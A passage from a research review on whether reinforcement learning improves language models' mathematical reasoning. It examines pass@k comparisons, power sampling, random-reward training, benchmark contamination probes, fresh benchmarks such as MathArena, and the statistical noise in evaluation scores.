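Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, took the 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it, and sampled the base model 64 times on each. It solved all 29 at least once. Its pass@1 on them was already 23.5% and its pass@8 was 78%, so these problems were never far beyond its ability. The original failures came from a single run in which the model always took its most likely token. The result is weak evidence about problems that a base model almost never solves.

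In the same study, Du and colleagues examined how short training changed another small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when answers had to appear in the required format, but much less when the grader ignored format, so most of the early gain came from following the format. With 2,000 more training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they count as a modest gain in reasoning. Other researchers have raised some models' scores with random rewards, which can't teach any mathematics.

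Karan and Du (2025) proposed power sampling, a method that needs no training. It draws whole solutions with probability proportional to *p*<sup>α</sup>, where *p* is the solution's probability under the base model and α is greater than 1. This strongly favours solutions that were already likely under the base model.

Lowering the temperature changes probabilities one token at a time, while power sampling reweights whole solutions. Power sampling therefore favors openings that lead to one likely solution over openings that lead to many less likely ones. Suppose a model chooses opening A with 40% probability and always reaches the same solution from it. It chooses opening B with 60% probability and reaches one of six solutions, each with an overall probability of 10%. With α = 4, the equivalent low temperature compares 0.6⁴ with 0.4⁴ and picks B about 84% of the time. Power sampling gives A's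 solution a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and B's six solutions a total weight of 6 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0006, so it picks A about 98% of the time.

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible solutions, so the method approximates the distribution by repeated rewriting. As *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the model writes a block of 192 tokens. The sampler then picks a random earlier point, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version depending on how likely each version is. It does this ten times per block. By the paper's formula, a solution of 3,072 tokens requires generating roughly 123,000 tokens, or 40 times its own length, all of which a pass@1 score counts as one attempt.

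Karan and Du reported that power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on MATH-500. Guo and colleagues built a faster version that does most of its rewriting where the model is uncertain, and it scored 75.8% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Later tests on other models were less favourable. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5% on MATH-500, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. Across three model pairs, power sampling achieved 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME, it did no better than always taking the most likely token and nearly doubled the share of responses with no final answer. Power sampling makes a model's likely solutions even likelier, which helps when they are right, but they are right less often on hard problems.

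Zhang and colleagues then tried to find out which of the trained model's choices matter. They ran the base model and its trained version side by side. Wherever the two preferred the same next token, the base model carried on by itself. Where they differed, at about 4% of positions, the text took the trained model's token. They also tested simpler ways to imitate the trained model. These are the results on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025:

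| How the text was generated | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Same opening, base model's own top token where the two differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Base model, "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Trained model's token where the two differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

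The 4% of tokens that were borrowed recovered about 90% of the gain. A single opening word that the trained model habitually uses recovered about a third. Adding "Wait" by rule made results much worse, although the trained model uses the word often. In successful solutions, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and under 3% were words such as "Wait" and "Alright".

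This fits *Base models know how to reason, thinking models learn when*, a 2025 paper by Venhoff and others. According to Zhang and colleagues, that paper found that reasoning models mainly learn when to use abilities the base model already has, such as backtracking. The base model could evidently carry out most of each solution. But 4% of a 6,200-token answer is about 250 tokens, and each of them affects what follows. On these problems, training mostly taught the model which 250 tokens to change, and to what. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined.

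At *k* = 256, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. The mixture of the two solved 67.5%, a lead that is statistically significant over the trained model but not quite over the base model. So the trained model's choices can widen coverage when the base model's variety is kept, even though the trained model alone covers no more problems than the base model.

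### The case that training adds ability

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object to pass@k because it counts a right answer as a success even when a base model reaches it by faulty or incomplete reasoning, as in the problem about the town. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged the chains, and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand. By this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B stayed ahead of its base model at every *k* up to 1,024.

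They also explain why a reward for the answer alone should improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance that a sound chain of thought ends in the right answer, β the chance that an unsound one does, and *p* the share of attempts with sound reasoning. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in a large group of attempts the average advantages are

$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{unsound}} = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

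If *p* = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the average reward is 0.41 and σ is about 0.49, so sound attempts get +1.00 on average and unsound ones get −0.43. Training makes sound reasoning more common as long as α is larger than β.

The argument explains how RLVR can improve reasoning that no program checks. It doesn't settle the dispute, because if *p* is zero, training has no sound attempts to reinforce. Yue and colleagues could accept the derivation and still say that the sound solutions came from the base model. The experimental result is the stronger objection, but it depends on the judge's accuracy. With 1,024 attempts per problem, one wrong approval is enough to count a problem as solved, and a judge that requires every step to be shown may reject a base model's terser solutions.

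Most experiments may also stop training too early. For the 2025 ProRL paper, Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on several kinds of task, with measures to keep its outputs varied. They concluded that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. They started from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, so ProRL tests what RLVR adds to a model that can already reason at length.

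Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, retested the ProRL models. Four of them had also worked on ProRL. They used up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 on some puzzles, and counted the questions that each model solved at least once. These are the counts for the second ProRL model:

| Solved by | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1,349 | 1,039 |
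| Only the ProRL model | 9 | 39 |
| Only the starting model | 62 | 113 |
| Neither | 127 | 666 |

The ProRL model gained 48 questions and lost 175. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model that solves a question once in 8,000 attempts may solve it in one run and not in another. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses. Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains in every other model they tested, though the difference was small for the larger ones. One 14-billion-parameter model lost 23 questions and gained 8.

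The new successes are still worth taking seriously. An earlier ProRL model kept its lead over the starting model up to the largest *k* on three kinds of puzzle: colouring a graph, planning how to move boxes, and working out the rule that changes one row of coloured cells into another. Their answers are long and nearly impossible to guess, so luck can hardly explain these gains. Luck could explain part of the ProRL model's losses, however. The starting model overtook it on puzzles with short answers, such as counting the legs of a group of animals, where the starting model rose from 4% to 40% between 1 and 1,024 attempts and the ProRL model rose from 28% to 30%. The starting model also finished ahead on AIME 2024, by 93.3% to 83.3%, but at 8,192 attempts per problem even blind guessing would score nearly 100%.

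The practical gain could be large even where no new problems became solvable. On one set of graph-colouring problems, the ProRL model solved 96% at the first attempt and the starting model 12%, though both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. Only the first-attempt figures matter to a user who has no way to check answers, because that user could not pick out a correct answer from many attempts.

RLVR gets no training signal from problems that the model always fails, which limits how much it can improve the model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this limit. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems that the model rarely or never solved. A teacher wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems. The model trained on the solutions, then went through ordinary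 reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the cycle three times with five models.

Average pass@256 over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The new models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the original models had failed in all 256 attempts. The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, which implies that the new models failed 38 problems that the original models had solved.

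The teacher's solutions make this a mixture of reinforcement learning and distillation, and Cai and colleagues did not test a model trained on those solutions alone. The experiments with 20 and 50 traces showed that a few dozen examples can greatly change how a model works. The starting scores are suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B got 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 23.3% with 256, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 20% for the Qwen3-8B base model with one attempt. If something in the set-up kept models from finishing or presenting their answers, training could raise pass@256 by fixing that.

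*Select and Improve* (2026) shows more directly, in a controlled experiment, how earlier training limits what reinforcement learning can do. The researchers fine-tuned models on artificial problems with two to five steps, using solutions that worked forwards, backwards, or in a direction chosen at random. They then trained the models on longer problems with reinforcement learning. Models that knew only one strategy improved on problems of six to nine steps but levelled off at about 60% (forwards) or 50% (backwards). The model that had seen both strategies learned to choose the right one for each type of problem and did better. The single-strategy models never came up with the strategy they were missing, but they did learn to apply the one they knew to longer problems, which is a practical gain in ability.

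These experiments favour the view that RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already sometimes do, with modest new abilities when answers are hard to guess or training starts from richer material. None of the models tested had more than 32 billion parameters. The leading laboratories train much larger models for longer and do not publish the base models, so outside researchers cannot run the same comparison on them.

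### Equal tokens instead of equal attempts

Models given the same number of attempts can use different amounts of computation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the trained model wrote 6,504 tokens per attempt and the base model 3,248, so two attempts by the base model took about as many tokens as one by the trained model. The base model solved 52.5% of the AIME problems with 128 attempts, compared with 51.9% for the trained model with 64. When both models had the same number of attempts, their scores did not become equal until 256 attempts each.

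That comparison assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer. Many short attempts beat long thinking in Ma and colleagues' theorem-proving tests, for instance, where a proof checker did this. Without a checker, the usual substitute is a majority vote, and the results are much less favourable to short answers:

| On 120 AIME problems | Tokens per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, one attempt | 3,248 | 10.0% |
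| Trained model, one attempt | 6,504 | 19.3% |
| Base model, vote over 16 | about 52,000 | 16.7% |
| Trained model, vote over 16 | about 104,000 | 25.8% |

The voting scores are averages over the four competition years that Zhang and colleagues report. At equal tokens, the base model gets two attempts, and a vote between two answers is no more accurate than a single answer. If each answer is right with probability *p*, both are right with probability *p*², and exactly one is right with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), in which case a random pick is right half the time. The total is *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*. The fair comparison is therefore 10.0% for the base model against 19.3% for the trained model. Even with eight times as many tokens, the base model's vote scored no higher than the trained model's single attempt.

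If a model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, adding votes makes the wrong result more certain. The base model found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 30.0% of the problems, but the vote picked it on only 16.7%.

These figures are for a base model, and an instruction-tuned model usually writes tidier short answers. We can estimate the most that voting could achieve with such a model. In Wang and colleagues' tests on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 6.7% with 1,729 tokens per answer, and Qwen3-4B with thinking on scored 68.0% with 16,466. Nine short answers therefore use slightly fewer tokens than one long answer. A vote can only succeed if at least one of the nine is right. For a given average score, the chance of that is highest when every problem is equally hard, so voting could score at most 1 − (1 − 0.067)⁹, or about 46%. If the model's true average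 were 10%, the limit would be 61%. Actual voting would fall well short of either figure, so the long answer is clearly better here at equal tokens. However, part of the gap is due to the models coming from different generations.

On easier problems, several short answers are more likely to match one long one. The reasoning model s1.1, which was trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scored 90.2% on MATH with 2,942 tokens per answer, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 82.7% with 496. Five of the short answers use fewer tokens than one long one, and a vote among them would need to correct fewer than half of the instruction-tuned model's errors to match s1.1's score. Whether it could depends on how many of those errors are random rather than repeated on every attempt.

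## Tests the models may already have seen

MATH and AIME 2024, which supply much of the evidence so far, consist of old competition problems whose solutions are widely available online. A model pretrained on these problems may recall an answer instead of working it out. This contamination can raise the scores of both reasoning and non-reasoning models and make the gap between them look smaller or larger than it is.

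Suppose a reasoning model can work out 60% of a test's problems and a non-reasoning model 30%. If half the problems have leaked into the training data and both models can recall those answers, they score 80% and 65%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 15. If only the reasoning model can recall them, the scores are 80% and 30%, and the gap grows to 50 points. Leaked problems can also distort comparisons of the same model before and after reinforcement learning. If the training only got the non-reasoning model to recall answers from its earlier training data, its score would rise from 30% to 65%, which would look like a large improvement in reasoning.

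The gap between two models is also limited when the non-reasoning model already scores high. DeepSeek-V3 scored 90.2% on MATH-500, so no reasoning model could lead it by more than 9.8 points.

### Finishing a half-shown problem

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to test for contamination indirectly. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, showed models only the first part of a problem and let them continue it. One MATH-500 problem asks how many integers *n* > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Given only the words up to "*n* > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word, worked through it and gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

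The table shows the percentage of problems that each model completed word for word when given the first 80%, 60% or 40% of the text.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8 / 54.6 / 39.2 | 40.2 / 21.2 / 8.2 | 17.8 / 3.8 / 0.6 |
| AMC | 55.4 / 42.2 / 36.1 | 49.4 / 33.7 / 28.9 | 4.8 / 0 / 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 / 20.0 / 16.7 | 30.0 / 13.3 / 10.0 | 13.3 / 0 / 0 |
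| AIME 2025 | 16.7 / 0 / 0 | 10.0 / 0 / 0 | 10.0 / 0 / 0 |
| Minerva | 2.9 / 0.4 / 0 | 2.9 / 0.4 / 0 | 2.2 / 0 / 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 5.0 / 0 / 0 | 4.0 / 0 / 0 | 5.0 / 0 / 0 |

The first figure in each cell is the least informative, because the last fifth of a problem is often predictable. Even Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems when given the first 80% of the text. The 60% figures are much clearer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of the MATH-500 problems but none from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, both of which came out after the model. Mathematical ability can't explain this, since even a brilliant mathematician couldn't guess the exact wording of the rest of a question.

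When shown 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6%, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%. This is weaker evidence that the model had memorised the answers, because it may have recalled the rest of each question and then solved it in the ordinary way. The probe also can't detect reworded copies, so a score of zero does not prove that a test was absent from the training data.

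Wu and colleagues found similar memorisation in Qwen3, which matters because so many of the matched experiments used Qwen models. Two copies of one Qwen model have seen the same leaked problems, but training may make one copy better at recalling them. Yue and colleagues found that base models also overtook their RLVR-trained versions on Minerva, where leaked problems are an unlikely explanation because Qwen models could hardly ever complete that test's problems.

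### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLVR for 300 steps, but instead of checking its answers, they gave each attempt a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

They tried several other rewards as well:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
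|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 | not stated |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

On MATH-500, a reward that contained no information raised the score about three quarters as much as correct rewards did. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, correct rewards did clearly better than the substitutes. Coin-toss, wrong-answer and other substitute rewards changed the score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models usually gained little from random rewards or got worse, although correct rewards still helped several of them. Some of Qwen's gain also comes from an understated starting score, because the base model did better without the chat template.

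Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code, which it had no way to run, and then make up the output. Before the extra training, it wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. In one example, the made-up output for the distance between two points was 10.816653826391969, which is correct to the last digit. The model solved 60.9% of the problems where it wrote code and 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as high as 95.6%.

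The researchers could bring out the habit without any training. When they made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", Qwen's score rose by 15 points, to 64.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell by 21.6 points. A large part of the apparent improvement in Qwen's reasoning was therefore a change in how it set out its answers, and that change helped only because of what the model had already learned.

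### Why random rewards can help

A coin-toss reward gives correct and incorrect attempts the same average advantage, zero, so the updates should cancel out over time. Researchers have three main explanations for why the score rises anyway.

#### A bias in the algorithm

Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1. Clipping discourages a round of training from moving a token's probability more than about 20% above or below its old value. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, but for a token at 0.85 the limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Because the upper limit affects only less likely tokens, random updates can strengthen what the model already tends to do, such as writing code.

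Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary updates were at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The calculation is not decisive, because random updates partly cancel over many steps while even a small bias adds up. Their experiments are a stronger objection, because accuracy often rose with clipping off and sometimes fell with it on. Shao and colleagues had found that accuracy improved with clipping but did not reliably improve without it.

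Chance probably accounts for some of this disagreement. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and random rewards from different random seeds, and the score went up with one seed and down with another. Two algorithms without GRPO's biases left the score flat, as theory predicts. The researchers also ran GRPO on a simple choice between two equally good options, and it drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start. GRPO's bias is therefore real, but it can raise or lower a language model's score.

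#### Memorised problems

Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards mainly help Qwen retrieve solutions it has already seen, a hypothesis that *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also starts from. To test it, they generated arithmetic problems that no model could have read, each a random expression with up to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 more, once with 5-step expressions and once with 10-step ones.

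Because the answers often have many decimals, exact matches are rare, and the researchers gave partial credit for a close answer:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here *a* is the model's answer, *b* is the correct one and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 50 and the model gives 50.4, the reward is 1 − 0.2 − 0.004 = 0.796.

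With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, and these mostly disappeared on the 10-step ones. Reversing the correct rewards quickly ruined the model's performance. These results fit the memorisation account, but the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. Qwen gets worse at them as the number of steps increases, so its lack of skill could also explain the results.

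#### Existing strength

In *Mirage or Method?* (ICLR 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues examined a wider set of surprising claims: that training on a single example can match training on a whole dataset, that rewards need not be accurate, and that a model can learn from wrong attempts alone. They found that many of these results hold only when the model is already strong on the task, while standard reinforcement learning with correct rewards also works on harder tasks.

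*Mirage or Method?* measures a model's strength by pass@k, but memorising problems also raises pass@k. Qwen's high pass@k on MATH-500 could therefore come from skill, leaked problems or both.

Chen and colleagues also favour model strength as the explanation for gains from random rewards. Trained with such rewards, a version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, and then collapsed when they trained it without clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make a similar gain, even though it may also have seen the test, so contamination alone is evidently not enough to produce the effect. But they note that the distilled model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so its gain doesn't show that the effect can occur without contamination.

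Their mathematical argument has a gap as well. If *n* of *G* attempts are correct, they calculate the average "damage" from random rewards, meaning the useful signal lost, as

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 attempts, the damage is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when either 14 or 2 are correct, so it is no smaller for a model that is usually right than for one that is usually wrong. In every case the damage equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have provided, which means that rewards assigned by coin toss give no useful signal on average. The formula may help explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

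#### A test without real questions

The best evidence against a purely memorisation-based account comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, autumn 2026). The researchers applied correct and random rewards to versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its training, then tested them on computer-generated arithmetic problems. For versions from late pretraining, correct rewards helped and random ones did little. For versions from mid-training, a later stage with more curated and task-focused data, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy.

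To rule out differences in the attempts as an explanation, they trained a version from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training on the same attempts with the same random rewards. Over 16 runs on attempts by the mid-training version, the mid-training version gained 13.7 points on average and the pretraining version gained 2.9. On attempts by the pretraining version, the mid-training version gained 4.5 points on average and the pretraining version gained 0.6. One run on these attempts took the mid-training version from 13.5% to 80.0%, but such runs must be rare, because the average gain was so much smaller.

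They then replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, the score still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run ever scored above 23%. The random tokens contained no real question to remember, so recall of leaked problems can't explain the gain. The model may still have practised many problems of the same kind during mid-training, but that would be familiarity with the task more than contamination.

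*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. Memorisation probably contributed a good deal to Qwen's gains on MATH-500, given how many of its problems the model could complete and how little random rewards helped on AIME 2025, but such gains can also arise in other ways. Studies measuring the effect of reasoning training should train another copy with random rewards as a control, over several seeds. Compared with that control in the original experiment, 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained clearly depend on rewarding correct answers.

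### Training on the test itself

A test can be uninformative even if none of its problems have leaked. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, published by the Association for Computational Linguistics, compared two ways of preparing for a benchmark. One model went through reinforcement learning on the benchmark's official training set, which is allowed, and another on the test problems themselves, which is cheating. They call the difference between the two scores on the test the Oracle Performance Gap:

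$$\text{OPG} = \text{score after training on the test set} - \text{score after training on the training set}$$

A model that learned from the training set did almost as well as one that had practised on the exact benchmark questions. One could take this as good news, but it also means that training on the training set already achieves nearly all the improvement the benchmark can measure, so the benchmark cannot be used to tell which training methods are better.

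The researchers then tried problems that differed more from the training set, problems of varying difficulty, and counterfactual problems. A counterfactual problem changes something the solver normally takes for granted. In an invented example, a car travels at 60 km per hour for 25 minutes, but an hour has 50 minutes. The familiar method gives a distance of 25 km, but the right answer is 30 km. Models trained with existing reinforcement-learning methods struggled on all these tests despite strong benchmark scores. The gains from reasoning training may therefore be narrower than a standard test suggests, and checking for leaked problems would not reveal this.

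### New problems

The most direct way to avoid contamination is to use problems written after the model was trained. MathArena tested models within hours or days of a competition, before developers could realistically have trained on the problems. Balunovic and colleagues also compared the models with human contestants to account for some years being harder than others. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than their AIME 2025 results and the human scores would predict, and QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, which is less well known and probably less common in training data.

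Their full results include some non-reasoning models, so they also show how large the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models is on new problems. OpenAI and DeepSeek released all four models below before the 2025 competitions. The AIME 2024 scores are the developers' own, from the comparisons earlier in this report.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 11.7 | 5.8 |
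| o1 | 74.4 | 81.7 | 48.3 |
| Gap | 65.1 | 70.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2 | 25.0 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 70.0 | 41.7 |
| Gap | 40.6 | 45.0 | 28.4 |

Both DeepSeek models scored lower on AIME 2025, although human contestants found it easier. Leaked problems may have raised their 2024 scores by similar amounts, leaving the gap between them almost unchanged. Neither gap shrank on AIME 2025. The HMMT gaps are narrower, but the problems are harder and the non-reasoning models were already close to zero. Guo and colleagues also found a similar lead on both years of AIME in their experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B. Contamination distorts the individual scores, but it doesn't explain most of the lead that reasoning models have on competition problems.

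A model released after a competition may have seen its problems in training. DeepSeek released an updated V3, still a non-reasoning model, in March 2025, after both AIME 2025 and HMMT. It scored 50.0% on AIME and 29.2% on HMMT, about double the original V3's scores. It may have seen the problems, or DeepSeek may have trained it to reason more, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Some problems are not entirely original even on the day of the competition. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions online for 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, mostly easy ones, and for only one HMMT problem.

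MathArena now replaces its research-paper questions every month and retires each set after three months. Models can run code but can't search the web, where they could find the papers. Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model's scores on sets from before and after its release are almost always consistent, which suggests little contamination. These are the results for three models on the latest sets:

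| Model | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5% | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9% | 64.2% | 45.7% |

A sharp fall in a model's score on the newest questions, like Kimi's in October, can be a sign that the older questions were in its training data. But each set has only about 50 questions, and a fall of that size is roughly twice its standard error, so chance or a harder mix of topics could also explain it.

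MathArena estimates that the best score across all its current tests, including formal proofs, rose from a little under 20% to 80.6% in a year. Contamination can hardly explain such a large rise on questions that keep changing. However, MathArena stopped adding non-reasoning models to its competition leaderboard because they consistently did worse, so its best-protected tests offer little evidence about how large the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models is now.

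### Altered problems

Changing an old problem is easier than writing a new one. *GSM-Symbolic*, which researchers at Apple first published in 2024, turned GSM8K's problems into templates and filled them with different names and numbers. A model that can apply the method should do equally well on every version. The models of the time generally did worse when only the numbers changed. Adding a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer lowered scores by up to 65%.

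Changing the numbers in a problem tests for a narrow kind of memorisation. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had probably seen the original problems, remained accurate when they changed the numbers. When they put the same mathematics into a different story, the model dropped its habit of writing code. Balunovic and colleagues point out that an altered problem still relies on the same pattern of reasoning as the original, so a model can benefit from having learned that pattern.

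Later results on variants of GSM8K do not show a consistent advantage for reasoning models. On GSM-Plus, which also consists of altered GSM8K problems, the non-reasoning model that Shim and colleagues tested beat one reasoning model and scored just below another.

MathArena has applied the idea to research mathematics. For the first version of its BrokenArXiv test, in early 2026, the team altered true statements from new papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. Models regularly produced supposed proofs. By August, the test used real claims that recent papers had refuted, and none of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses presented a false proof as valid. Of these, 77 identified the statement as false, and the other 91 stated that the model could not prove it.

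Other reasoning models are less reliable. On the October 2026 BrokenArXiv set, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.8%, but Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8%, below the 66.7% a model would get by always declining to give a proof. Gemini 4 Argon did this poorly despite scoring 83.0% on that month's final-answer questions.

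## Re-evaluations: how much the measuring procedure moves the score

New problems rule out leaked answers, but scores still vary with chance, the token limit, the rule for extracting the answer and the software that runs the model. When researchers re-ran published reasoning models under the same conditions, several reported gains disappeared, but the large gaps between reasoning and non-reasoning models remained.

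### Chance

The standard error from the first section, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), is about 9 percentage points for a score of 50% on 30 AIME problems and about 1.3 for a score of 90% on the 500 problems in MATH-500. A 5-point lead could easily be luck on AIME, but probably not on MATH-500.

Repeated runs reduce only part of this error. If the model solves problem *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and the evaluator averages *R* runs over *N* problems, the variance of the score is

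$$\frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{N} + \frac{\text{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{N R}$$

The first term comes from the choice of problems and the second from sampling. Only the second contains *R*.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B ten times on AIME 2024. The model averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. By the binomial formula, a single run at that score has a total standard error of 8.3 points. Because the errors from run variation and problem choice add as squares, problem choice contributes about 6.7 points. Averaging ten runs cuts the error from run variation from 4.8 to 1.5 points, but the total falls only to 6.9, and no number of runs could bring it below 6.7.

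A paired comparison avoids much of this because both models face the same easy and hard problems. Suppose model A solves 450 of 500 problems and model B solves 440. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so a 2-point lead is weak evidence that A is better. But suppose the models disagree on only 20 problems, with A alone right on 15 and B alone right on 5. The other 480 problems don't help show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of the 20, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen only about 4% of the time. If they disagreed on 100 problems, 55 to 45, the lead would still be 2 points, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 37% of the time.

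This is the idea behind McNemar's test. It needs results for each problem, which many papers don't publish. With several runs per problem, the evaluator can instead take the difference between the two success rates on each problem and divide the standard deviation of those differences by √*N*.

### Which gains held up

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the effect of chance by running nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest variation on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The 15-point figure is most likely the gap between a model's best and worst runs, because sampling can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points on 30 problems, and no standard deviation in their results table exceeds 9.

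Settings changed scores as much as seeds did. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which restricts sampling to the more probable tokens, moved them by up to 8. Across five computer clusters with different hardware, one model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points and another's by up to 6. Some of that variation is probably chance too, since the best and worst of five ten-run averages would typically differ by 3 to 6 points even on identical hardware.

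They then re-ran a set of published models with ten seeds on AIME and three on MATH-500, tuning the sampling settings for each. These are some of the results:

| Starting model | Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| | Open-RS3 (reinforcement learning) | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
| | STILL-3 (reinforcement learning) | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
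| | DeepScaleR (reinforcement learning) | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| | Oat-Zero (reinforcement learning) | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| | Alibaba's instruction tuning | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| | OpenThinker (reasoning traces) | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |
| | OpenThinker2 (reasoning traces) | 53.0 | 41.0 | 81.6 |

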